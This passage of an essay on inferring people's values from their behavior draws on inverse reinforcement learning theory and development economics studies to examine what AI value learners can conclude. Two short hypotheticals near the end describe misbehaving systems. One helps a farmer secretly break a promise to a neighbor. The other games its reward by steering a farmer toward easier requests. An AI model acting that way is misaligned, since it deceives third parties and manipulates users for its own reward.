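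Dandekar and colleagues used both confidence and tasks with an obvious answer, such as a choice between a car that drove normally and one that hit a guardrail. Their quality checks excluded 113 of 259 participants. Removing so many people can change whose values the data represent, so developers should check whether the people they exclude differ from those they keep in language, income or experience.

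Dandekar and colleagues also recommend showing raters what the AI can currently do before asking them to choose. The examples have to be representative, because leaving out the AI's failures would give raters false beliefs and influence their choices.

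## Checking the estimate before relying on it

An estimate of someone's values, whether it comes from purchases or from ratings of chatbot answers, depends on assumptions about what the person believed, how patient they were and how carefully they chose. Some of these assumptions will be slightly wrong, and even a small mistake about patience or beliefs may cause a large error in the estimate.

### How much damage a small mistake can do

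In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider an observer who knows a person's complete policy. The observer assumes some rule for how people choose and finds a reward function that reproduces the policy exactly. There are finitely many states and actions, the person can reach every state, and any reward function is allowed.

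Skalse and Abate measure the observer's error by comparing how the inferred and true reward functions rank all possible policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if opposite, and about 0.5 if unrelated. The table shows what the observer can be sure of after getting only one part of the rule wrong.

| What the observer gets wrong | When the result holds | What the observer can be sure of |
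|---|---|---|
| The discount factor, by any amount | Potential shaping never changes the policy, and in at least one state the person's action affects what happens next | No guarantee of a distance below 0.5 |
| The transition probabilities, by any amount, even for one action in one state | Moving reward between an action's possible results never changes the policy if the average stays the same | No guarantee of a distance below 0.5 |
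| The noise *σ*, by any amount | The person follows the softmax rule | The ranking is exactly right |

The policy conditions in the first two rows hold for both softmax and perfect choice, so these results apply to most of the methods in use. People act on the odds as they see them, so an observer who overlooks a person's false belief uses the wrong transition probabilities.

Suppose a neighbor cares only about money and has a discount factor of 0.9. Fertilizer costs 20 now and returns 30 on average at harvest, one period later, so buying is better by 7. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.91 looks for a reward *b* for buying and a reward *h* for the harvest such that *b* + 0.91*h* = 7. One solution is *b* = −903 and *h* = 1,000. These rewards fit perfectly, but with the correct factor they make buying worse by 3, so an assistant that used them would advise against buying.

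A mistake about the environment can do the same. To put numbers on one of Skalse and Abate's examples, suppose a robot on a slippery grid tries to go right, and is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Moves to the left earn the opposite amounts. Both functions average 1 for trying to go right, so they produce the same behavior. If the grid dries out and the robot always moves straight, it will go right under the first function and left under the second.

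Misjudging the noise is less of a problem because doubling *σ* doubles every estimated difference in value without changing their order. But the sizes still matter for some predictions. If a farmer buys in 27% of springs and the true *σ* is 10, an observer who sets *σ* to 20 will correctly infer that not buying is better, but will think it is better by 20 instead of 10. A rebate of 15 would make buying the better choice for this farmer, and the observer would wrongly predict that it wouldn't.

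An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), proves a more encouraging result for observers who only need to know which policy is best. If they have the right discount factor and transition probabilities, they can use the softmax rule to find the best policy for anyone who takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes, whatever the exact pattern of that person's mistakes.

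### Whether prior knowledge reduces the danger

These are worst-case theorems, so a single pair of very different reward functions that fit the same behavior is enough to rule out a guarantee. But nobody would believe that a farmer values a harvest at 1,000 and the purchase at −903. An observer who knows that fertilizer costs 20 can set *b* to −20 and get an *h* of 29.7, which is almost right, even with the wrong factor of 0.91.

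Skalse and Abate accept part of this reply, noting that their negative results may not hold if the observer can rule out enough reward functions in advance. For instance, if only one event in the environment carries reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best. But the true reward function has to be among those the observer allows. For example, an observer who assumes that farmers care only about money can't infer that they dislike fertilizer.

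The reply also works only if the mistake is small. Hao and colleagues' estimates for Iowa farmers went as low as 0.681, while most studies assume at least 0.9. If the neighbor's factor is 0.68 and the observer assumes 0.95, then even with *b* fixed at −20 the observer will estimate *h* at about 21 instead of 30, and may think the neighbor doesn't much want a bigger harvest. Beliefs can be wrong by more than the factor is in this example.

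*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of choice led to large errors in the inferred rewards. The errors shrank as the models improved, so even imperfect measurements of beliefs and patience are worth making, as long as the observer then tests the resulting estimate.

### Predicting people in different circumstances

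The first test is to predict the behavior of people whose circumstances differ from those in the data. Rawat and Rust describe structural models as a way of "crash testing" a policy by simulation before a government adopts it. The simulation is useful only if the model can predict a change that has already happened.

In 2006, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin checked a model of parents' decisions against an experiment in Mexico that paid families in randomly chosen villages to keep their children in school. They fitted the model without using any data on how families responded to the subsidy, then predicted the response. Their predictions broadly matched the experiment's results. They could predict the response because the cost of schooling already varied among families without the subsidy. A child who could earn more by working gave up more income by going to school.

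The same test works in the district where 20% of farmers buy fertilizer and 40% can pay for it, according to a survey of their cash. A model that ignores cash and a model that uses the survey both fit the 20% exactly. If randomly chosen farmers are given a loan, the first model predicts that 20% will buy, while the second predicts 50%, because half of the farmers who can already pay do buy. If 200 out of 400 farmers with the loan buy, the first model is clearly wrong.

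Testing the models on held-out farmers from the original group would not have revealed this, because both models predict 20% for them. A correct prediction tests only what changed between the groups, so the second model could correctly predict the loan's effect and still be wrong about what farmers believe about the weather.

### Looking for values that move when they shouldn't

An easier test is to estimate the same people's values at different times. If a household's estimated dislike of fertilizer is 25 at planting and zero just after the harvest, the estimate is probably measuring a shortage of cash. Carvalho and colleagues found that people favored immediate money before payday but not afterward, which may likewise reflect a shortage of cash.

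Another test is whether people choose differently when they get new information. *Spring Cleaning* (Kremer, Leino and colleagues, 2011) cites a study by Madajewicz and colleagues, which found that news about arsenic considerably affected which water source households in Bangladesh chose. Someone watching those households beforehand could have concluded that they didn't mind arsenic.

An estimate that stays the same across seasons is weaker evidence than one that changes, because some constraints never lift. A farmer who is always short of cash will seem to dislike fertilizer all year. Some tastes also change with the season, so the observer should decide in advance which values should stay the same.

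### Comparing rival models and stated values

The observer should next refit the model under other assumptions that a reasonable critic might make, and report the range of results. The observer should change the assumptions together as well as one at a time, because their effects can multiply. A refit can also give evidence against an assumption. In the Nairobi stove trial, impatience alone could explain people's low offers only if their weekly discount factor were about 0.84, which is hard to believe.

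People's own statements are a useful check on an estimate based on their choices, because statements and choices mislead in different ways. A survey can ask about a purchase that someone could never afford, but respondents can give an answer that sounds good without having to act on it. If choices and statements agree, the observer can be more confident in both. If they disagree, comparing the size of the gap across questions can help locate the problem.

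### What a walk to a spring says about a child's life

Kremer and colleagues' main study, in western Kenya, is a good case for these checks because its estimate is important and surprisingly low. A charity sealed natural springs in concrete, in random order, so that water came out of a pipe, away from dirty buckets and runoff. This protection cut fecal contamination at the spring by 66% and diarrhea among young children by about a quarter.

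Most households could choose between several sources, and a cleaner one was often farther away. Kremer and colleagues used a softmax model to work out how much extra walking people would accept to reach a protected spring. They then converted the walking into a value for a child's life:

1. On average, a year of access to a protected spring was worth 32.4 days of work to a household.
2. Protection prevented about 3.2 cases of child diarrhea per household per year, so each case prevented was worth 10.1 days.
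3. About 1.16 deaths follow from every 1,000 cases, so preventing one death was worth 8,742 days, or 35 years of work.
4. People valued a day of their time at about $0.088, which makes the value of preventing a child's death $769.

The 95% confidence interval runs from $555 to $1,281. It allows for sampling error, but not for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

The springs were free to use, so a lack of money could not stop anyone from choosing a cleaner one. Households with more assets did not value protection more. But cash matters in the last step, which converts walking time into money. The researchers asked 104 people how much they would pay for a protected spring and how much farther they would walk to one, then divided the first answer by the second. People with very little cash will give up a lot of time to save a dollar, so this method makes their time look nearly worthless.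 It values a day of their time at $0.088, which is 7% of the local daily wage. Kremer and colleagues also tried valuing time at a quarter of the wage, which raised the value of preventing a death to $2,715.

People can be short of time as well as money. Households with more children under three found walking significantly more burdensome and were slightly less willing to walk to a protected spring, although young children gain the most from clean water. An observer who ignored this burden would conclude that these parents cared less about their children's health.

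**Beliefs.** J-PAL's summary of the study suggests that people either do not understand that dirty water causes diarrhea or value children's health less than experts assume. It adds that, anecdotally, people do understand. The study partly supports this. People thought protected springs were cleaner, which seems to be why they preferred them. Those who knew about the link with diarrhea did not value protection more than others did.

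However, parents may know that dirty water causes diarrhea without knowing how much a protected spring helps. Kremer and colleagues point out that a typical child might have four bouts a year instead of five, which a parent could easily miss. By their figures, protection prevents a death in about 1 household in 270 each year. If parents thought the effect on deaths was a tenth as large, the same walking would imply that they valued preventing a death ten times as much, but nobody asked them how large they thought the effect was. Households with an extra year's experience of a protected spring valued it about the same, but a year may be too short to notice a change in something as rare as a death.

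Kremer and colleagues call $769 an upper bound because people may also like protected springs for other reasons, such as clearer water. The figure is an upper bound only if households know how much protection improves health. If they underestimate it, the true value could be higher.

**Attention.** The researchers asked households to list every source they could use, so they did not have to guess which ones people knew about. About 65% of households named at least one they had chosen not to use. People may still have gone to their usual spring out of habit, without thinking about diarrhea each time. A randomly assigned reminder about the health benefits, like the exercises in Nairobi, would have tested this.

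Fear of a bad outcome probably doesn't explain the low figure. A few more minutes of walking can't ruin a household, but a sick child may bring a large medical bill. So a household that disliked risk or was badly exposed to it should have been more willing to walk.

The table shows how much the result depends on assumptions. The first two rows give the published figures, and the other rows are calculated from the same data by multiplication.

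| Assumption | Implied value of preventing one child's death |
|---|---|
| A day of time is worth $0.088 | $769 |
| A day is worth a quarter of the local wage | $2,715 |
| A day is worth the full local wage | About $11,000 |
| A day is worth $0.088, and reported walking times need no correction for error | About $2,000 |
| A day is worth $0.088, and households expect a tenth of the real effect on deaths | About $7,700 |
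| A day is worth the full wage, and households expect a tenth of the real effect | About $110,000 |

The full wage is probably too high, since paid work is not always available and children carry some of the water. But without a measure of what parents believed, we have no good reason to rule out the higher figures. Kremer and colleagues call the exact values speculative but are more confident that poor households are willing to give up little for preventive health care.

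### What people in Ghana and Kenya said

*Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,820 poor people in the two countries. The research organization IDinsight ran it in 2019 for GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most effective charities. Interviewers described a disease that would kill 20 people in 1,000 over ten years, and a medicine that would save 5 of those 20. They asked people how much they would pay for the medicine for themselves and for one of their children.

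The survey tried to account for limited cash and beliefs about risk in advance. People could spread the payments over ten years, and interviewers used pictures to teach them about small probabilities and then tested them. The main results include only the 63% who understood well enough. On average, they would pay $465 to protect a child under five, which implies a value of about $93,000 for preventing one death. For adults, the estimates ranged from about $67,000 to $90,000.

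Those amounts are in dollars adjusted for the lower prices in Ghana and Kenya, so they aren't directly comparable with $769. The Kenyan figure for young children, about $121,000, is roughly $50,000 at ordinary exchange rates. That is 65 times the estimate from the springs, but less than five times the estimate that values time at the full wage. Much of the difference therefore comes from the dollar value placed on an hour.

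The answers to Kremer and colleagues' own questions support the same conclusion. When they asked people to rank water sources instead of observing their trips, the estimated value of protection rose from 32.4 days of work to 56.2, which is less than double. When they asked people for an amount of money, the answer was $17.64 a year, about six times the $2.96 implied by the trips.

The stated values also depended on which numbers people heard first. In Kenya, people who first heard a price of 500 shillings for a year of protection gave answers twice as high as people who first heard 250. In the IDinsight survey, people first asked about a medicine that would save 10 in 1,000 offered only about 1.5 times as much as those first asked about one that would save 5, so the implied value of a life depended on which medicine came first.

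IDinsight also asked people to choose for their community between saving more children and giving more families $1,000. On average, they valued saving one child as much as about 91 of these payments. But GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots* (2025) reports that about 38% of people chose to save the children however much money was offered, even $10 million, and that the results depend strongly on how these people are counted. They may have been refusing to put a price on a life. GiveWell has since paid IDinsight to try better methods.

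Neither the walking nor the survey establishes what a child's life is worth to these parents. But the survey makes it hard to accept $769 as a measure of how much they care, and the audit gives two reasons to doubt it.

### Acting when several explanations survive

A government choosing which springs to protect may not need to settle on a single estimate of what protection is worth to a household. Protecting a spring cost $956, and upkeep costs about $32 a year. The busiest spring in the study served 59 households. If protection is worth $2.96 a year to each household, the benefit is $175 a year, which repays the cost in under seven years, ignoring interest. A higher value would strengthen the case. The least used spring served 8 households, and their combined benefit of $24 a year would not cover the upkeep. At the value health planners often use, about five times as high, protecting that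 spring would pay for itself in about ten years. The government can start with the busy springs and find out more before deciding about the less used ones.

A value learner can reason in the same way. Suppose three explanations for the farmer's refusals remain after every check. The table shows how much each action would help or harm the farmer, assuming the loan carries no interest, the farmer trusts the forecast, and considering an offer takes time worth 1.

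| What the system does | Farmer has a dislike worth 20 | Farmer has only 15 in cash | Farmer thinks a good year has a chance of 1 in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Orders fertilizer for the farmer on credit | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Offers a loan and a forecast, and lets the farmer decide | −1 | 9 | 9 |

If the explanations are equally likely, a system that keeps only its average estimate will put the dislike at about 7. Buying then looks better by 3, so the system places the order, which leaves a farmer who really dislikes fertilizer 10 worse off. A system that keeps all three explanations can detect this risk. It can also calculate that the offer is never more than 1 worse than the best action, while doing nothing and placing the order can each be 10 worse. Choosing the action with the smallest worst-case shortfall is called minimax regret.

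A stricter system might reject any action that could leave the farmer worse off at all. Here it would do nothing, which could deprive the farmer of a gain of 10. The more explanations it considers, the more often it will do nothing, because almost any action would leave the farmer worse off under some conceivable explanation. Its designers therefore have to decide which explanations are too far-fetched to count, and they can't determine this from the farmer's past choices.

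The system can also ask the farmer questions. The offer gains the farmer 5.7 on average, and a system that knew the right explanation could achieve 6.7, so questions are worthwhile if the time they take is worth less than 1 to the farmer. The system should ask questions whose answers could change what it does. "Would you want fertilizer if you could pay after the harvest?" separates a shortage of cash from the other two explanations, and a question about the chance of a good year separates pessimism from dislike. If the same action were best under every remaining explanation, the system would not need to ask.

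Skalse and Abate likewise suggest combining observed behavior with other data, and using planning methods that allow for a mistaken reward function. The offer in the table does some of both, because the farmer's response is new evidence. If the farmer buys, the system can discard dislike as an explanation. If the farmer refuses, dislike becomes more likely, but an unlisted obstacle may be the reason, so the system should repeat the offer in later years.

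## Cases where values and circumstances cannot be cleanly separated

If a farmer with a loan, a trusted forecast and full grain stores still refuses fertilizer, an observer will conclude that the farmer dislikes it. That may be true now, but the dislike may have come from ten years of being unable to afford it. An observer who infers values by removing an obstacle and seeing what the person does next is assuming that the obstacle did not change those values.

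### Learning not to want something

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thought this happens unconsciously, because it is painful to want something out of reach. He saw this as a problem for utilitarians, who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. They would see no harm in keeping the grapes from the fox, even though it thinks they are sour only because it can't have them.

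Suppose that after ten years with only 15 in cash each spring, the farmer has come to feel that good farmers don't need chemicals. The farmer now has a dislike of fertilizer worth 12, and a loan no longer leads to a purchase. The observer could keep offering loans for several years to see whether the dislike fades. If it does, the shortage was probably sustaining it, though the farmer may also have learned something about fertilizer over those years. If it doesn't, the farmer may have disliked fertilizer from the start, or may have done without it for too long to change. Choices from before the shortage would help, but there are none if the farmer was born poor.

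The economist Amartya Sen worried about people who have adjusted to severe deprivation. They may say they are fairly content, so a government that measures welfare by satisfaction will see little reason to help them. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that anyone who defends universal norms must distinguish among the things people desire. Her own norms are a list of capabilities, things everyone should be able to do or be. She admits that the list includes many things women over the ages have not wanted for themselves. She answers the charge of paternalism by saying that governments should make these things possible and leave people free to decline them. In the farmer's case, that would mean making credit available without pressing anyone to borrow.

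Critics think this still gives outsiders too much power. The IEA's *Amartya Sen as paternalist*, a post from a British free-market think tank, defends the traditional liberal view that people's choices are a reasonable guide to what they value. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued that the capability approach would dismiss the preferences of many disabled people as adaptive. The critics have a good point about evidence. An outsider may call a preference adaptive merely because the person is poor and wants little, but that person may have thought hard and cared more about other things. Rich people's tastes also form around what they can have, and few people propose correcting those tastes.

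Breakey notes that few writers on the subject would ignore adaptive preferences altogether. It helps to ask what the preference is meant to justify. For example, a woman who has stopped wanting an education may be right that her life is going well without one, but her contentment is a poor reason to close the school.

### Money worries and clear thinking

Poverty might also affect how well people choose, regardless of what they want. In the formal model, it could increase the noise *σ* or reduce the number of options a person considers.

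Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013), in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, tested 464 sugarcane farmers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu before and after their harvest. In the two weeks before the pre-harvest interview, 78% had pawned something, compared with 4% in the two weeks before the post-harvest interview. The farmers solved 4.35 out of 10 reasoning puzzles before the harvest and 5.45 after it. After the harvest, they were also faster and more accurate at a task in which they saw, for example, three fives and had to answer "three". The researchers compare the effect on the puzzles to three quarters of the effect of losing a night's sleep.

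The researchers ruled out the time of year as an explanation. Sugar mills stagger the harvest over several months, so the same month came before the harvest for some farmers and after it for others. The results were similar for 316 farmers who were first tested after the harvest but before they were paid, so tiredness from preparing for the harvest is an unlikely cause. Another hundred farmers took the tests only after the harvest and solved about as many puzzles as those who had seen the tests before, so practice does not explain the improvement either.

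In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making* (2016), Carvalho, Meier and Wang found no such effect among 3,821 Americans with household incomes of $40,000 or less. They randomly assigned people to take an online survey shortly before or after payday. Median spending over the previous week was 20% lower before payday in their first study and 33% lower in their second, but people did equally well on every test of thinking. The second study used the same counting task as in India and was large enough to detect an effect a tenth the size of the one found there. People also took similar risks before and after payday.

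The preference for immediate money before payday, mentioned earlier, was modest. Participants divided $500 between an earlier and a later check. When the earlier date moved from four weeks away to the same day, people surveyed before payday increased their earlier check by $10.60 more than people surveyed afterward did. The groups showed no such difference when choosing between a short survey soon and a longer one a month later, which suggests a lack of cash rather than a change in patience.

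Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2020) then reanalyzed the second study in *Scarcity and cognitive function around payday*. They point out that nearly half the participants had two paydays in the month, so someone a week before one payday might also be a week after another. People who finished the survey no more than three days before payday scored 4.8% lower than the after-payday group. However, participants chose when to answer, and people who leave a survey until late may differ in other ways. The researchers also acknowledge that the result depends on details such as whether they measure accuracy or speed.

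Later studies suggest that any general effect is small. Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance*, combined 14 studies with 30,341 participants. They estimate that more money raises scores by about 0.06 standard deviations, and they consider the evidence inconclusive on whether there is any effect. By comparison, Carvalho and colleagues put the effect on speed in the Indian data at 1.12 standard deviations. Mani and colleagues had also reported that poorer shoppers at a New Jersey mall did worse on tests after thinking about an expensive car repair. Collins, in *Replicating scarcity*, describes a project that repeated 20 scarcity studies. One of these was a version of the mall experiment, and the project found no significant effect for it.

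Uncertainty about income may impair thinking more than low income does. *Cognitive Droughts*, a study of Brazilian farmers, found that uncertainty consistently impaired thinking, while low income did so only in the poorest households. An observer might therefore mistake the effects of uncertainty for carelessness.

A shortage of money can make choices more consistent. People often refuse to swap something they were just given for something of similar value, even when chance decided who got what. Fehr, Fink and Jack (2022), in *Poor and Rational*, gave Zambian farmers randomly chosen household items and offered them trades. The farmers were more willing to trade the items they were given when money was tight, and changes in their thinking skills did not explain this. So an observer who discounts poor people's choices as muddled may be discarding good evidence of their values.

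### Whether patience is a stable trait

In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, Meier and Sprenger (2015) measured patience in 2007 and 2008 at a Boston center that helps people on low incomes with their taxes. Each participant made 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller amount sooner. The overall pattern of choices barely changed between the two years. For the 203 people who gave usable answers in both years, the correlation between their measured patience in 2007 and in 2008 was about 0.5. Individual changes were unrelated to changes in income, employment or family size, so some may be measurement error.

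The correlation is fairly good evidence of a lasting trait, but lasting circumstances could have produced some of it. The participants typically earned about $16,000 a year, and someone who was short of cash in both years would have looked impatient in both.

Sudden losses, however, may change patience itself. *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* reports a laboratory experiment in which losing income made people less patient. The experiment was run in a laboratory because people who have just lived through a drought may take money now simply to eat. If losses have the same effect outside the laboratory, a drought changes the farmer's values as well as their budget. This is compatible with the payday results, since people expect the lean days before payday and know they will soon end. A value learner could reasonably assume that patience stays the same over an ordinary month, but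 should measure it again after a disaster.

### Beliefs that people would rather keep

Giving people information is a good test of their values only if they are willing to receive it. In Malawi, only 34% of people picked up their HIV test results without payment. A payment of about $0.15, a tenth of a day's wage, raised this to 70%, and payments of up to $3 raised it above 90%. Mani and colleagues think such a small payment worked mainly by drawing attention to the results.

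But a small payment could also be enough for someone who would slightly prefer not to know. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 1 in 10 chance of being infected, and not knowing causes her 2 units of worry. Knowing that she was infected would cause her 50 units, and knowing that she wasn't would cause none, so the result would bring 5 units of worry on average. Treatment would be worth 20 units to her if she needed it, or 2 on average. Learning the result therefore adds 3 units of worry for a benefit of 2, so she would decline it unless she were paid something worth more than 1 unit to her. An observer who ignored worry would think the free result could only help her, and might conclude from her refusal that she didn't care about her health.

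The table shows, for each of three explanations, which offers would lead a person to learn the result. Someone who receives the result at home can still decline to open it.

| Why the person has not collected the result | Reminder | Home delivery | Small payment for collecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has forgotten about it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finds the trip slightly too costly | No | Yes | Yes |
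| Would slightly prefer not to know | No | No | Yes |

The woman might also persuade herself that her risk is only 1 in 50, because that is easier to live with. If an interviewer then asked her to show the probability with beans, her answer would partly reflect what she hoped was true. Correcting her belief could improve her decisions about treatment, but would also take away something she valued. The formal model leaves out the value of holding a belief, because its rewards depend on states and actions but not on what the person believes. Before correcting such a belief, the observer should ask whether the person wants to know.

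People can also hold convenient beliefs without any such motive. *Retrieval Failures and Consumption Smoothing* found that Zambian farmers, who live all year on the income from one harvest, underestimated their coming expenses by half. Prompting them to think through their expenses by category, without telling them anything new, raised the amount they remembered by 36 to 60%. So when a household runs out of money before the next harvest, the cause may be forgotten expenses rather than impatience or wishful thinking.

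### Promises that look like constraints

Suppose the farmer has promised a neighbor downstream not to use fertilizer, and says "I can't" when a seller calls. The farmer has the cash and wants the bigger harvest, but would refuse even if fertilizer paid 100 in a good year instead of 60. A higher return also wouldn't change the choice of a farmer who has only 15 in cash and can't afford fertilizer. A loan could help that farmer, but it wouldn't change the choice of the farmer who made the promise, and neither would insurance, a forecast or a reminder. After ruling out these explanations, an observer would conclude that the farmer dislikes fertilizer.

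An algorithm that infers constraints would do no better. If it classified the farmer's promise not to fertilize the field as a constraint, an assistant that treats constraints as obstacles might suggest a way to fertilize without the neighbor finding out. To tell a promise from a lack of means, the observer can ask whether the person would welcome a way around the restriction. A farmer who is short of cash would welcome a loan, while the farmer who made the promise would want the neighbor's permission.

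*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why promises are hard to represent with a reward function, which depends only on the current state and action. If two farmers have the same cash, grain and weather, but only one has made a promise, the function gives both the same reward for buying. Designers can fix this by adding the promise to the state, but only if they know it matters.

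Some values may have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Such a person may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. A bonus of 1 for moving should be enough to make an indifferent person move, but it will hardly affect someone torn between two ways of life. However, softmax noise can make an indifferent person behave in much the same way as a torn one. With a *σ* of 10, the bonus raises the indifferent person's chance of moving only from 50% to 52.5%. A utility function fitted to the torn person's choices would therefore give the two lives equal value, even though that person may be unable to compare them.

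### Explaining every refusal away

An observer who looks for hidden obstacles can make the opposite mistake and attribute every choice to them. If the farmer refuses a loan, the observer can blame pessimism. If a forecast doesn't change the farmer's mind, the observer can say the farmer distrusted it or, if the farmer trusted it, had some other fear. Meier and Sprenger repeat George Stigler and Gary Becker's 1977 warning that economists who can explain any change in behavior by a change in preferences learn nothing from doing so. The same applies to an observer who can explain any choice by a hidden constraint or bias.

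Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest limiting this freedom by assuming resource rationality, meaning that people's mistakes come from making sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. This would rule out explanations in which a person reliably works against their own goals, and it would give more weight to choices that people thought about for longer. The assumption is a reasonable starting point, but it can exclude the correct explanation. The seaweed farmers in Indonesia ignored pod size for 18 years, although tracking it would have taken little effort.

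Another safeguard is to decide in advance when to stop making offers. Suppose a system thinks the farmer is equally likely to dislike fertilizer or to face an obstacle that the system could remove. Each offer takes time worth 1 to the farmer. If the reason is an obstacle, each new kind of offer has an 80% chance of removing it, and the farmer then gains 10. If *p* is the probability that the reason is an obstacle, the farmer gains 8*p* − 1 on average from an offer, so it is worth making when *p* is above 1 in 8.

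After one refusal, *p* falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 6, so the system should make one more offer. After a second refusal, *p* is 1 in 26, and the system should accept the answer until something changes, such as the price. With the same possible gain or loss of 10 as before, ordering fertilizer without asking is better than making an offer only when *p* is above 3 in 4. This calculation leaves out how the farmer would feel about not being consulted.

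### When to overrule a choice

Economists disagree about what could justify going against someone's choices. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule under which one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, regardless of how the options are presented. If the person's choice depends on which option is the default, the rule leaves the options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel would set a choice aside only on evidence that the person misunderstood the situation. For example, an American visitor to London who looks the wrong way and steps in front of a car has not shown a preference for being hit.

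This keeps the observer's opinions about what is good for people out of the analysis. But it would count the fox as better off without the grapes, since the fox is right about its options and always refuses the grapes.

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argue that behavior can reveal mistakes as well as preferences. Someone may pay extra to bet on heads because the last few tosses came up tails. If we assume only that this person wants the money and doesn't otherwise care how the coin lands, the bet reveals a false belief. That assumption is very safe for coins but less safe for a farmer's choice of fertilizer, because people can care about how they farm.

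Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden reject the search for underlying preferences, which they call preference purification. They argue that economists who do this assume each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, and that human psychology prevents this agent from getting what it wants. Economists, they say, have given no psychological reason to believe that such an agent exists. The objection is serious when the observer has to guess what someone would want after correcting many biases at once. It is weaker for the farmer with 15 in cash, who can say that they would buy fertilizer if they had the money.

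### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should aim to satisfy a person's preferences only in narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one goal against another. A general assistant should instead follow standards for good assistants, and the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. When someone's preferences change, conflict or fail to rank the options, telling an assistant to satisfy them doesn't determine what it should do.

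Because people's preferences adapt to their circumstances, a system could satisfy people by teaching them to want less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar danger in a system that adds up its rewards across everything users ask for. Suppose the system receives a reward of 10 for each request it fulfills. It can always give a farmer a weather report, but it can arrange a loan only half the time. It will then earn more on average by persuading the farmer to ask about the weather instead of a loan.

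A defender of preferences can reply that a good assistant still needs to know what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person being helped, so the assistant must still work out whether the farmer lacks cash or dislikes fertilizer. Negotiating the standards doesn't avoid the problem of adaptive preferences either, since people who have learned to expect little may ask for little. If experts have too much say in the standards, a farmer's refusal may be the only check on their power.

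For an ordinary purchase, the assistant would offer the loan and the forecast under both approaches and let the farmer decide. The approaches are more likely to differ if the farmer wants help deceiving the neighbor downstream, or if talking the farmer out of wanting fertilizer would be easier than arranging a loan. Governments face a similar choice when people have stopped asking for something. If they go by present preferences, a district where nobody applies for credit doesn't need a lender. Nussbaum's view gives a reason to provide one anyway, but if nobody uses it, the money could have paid for something the farmers did ask for.
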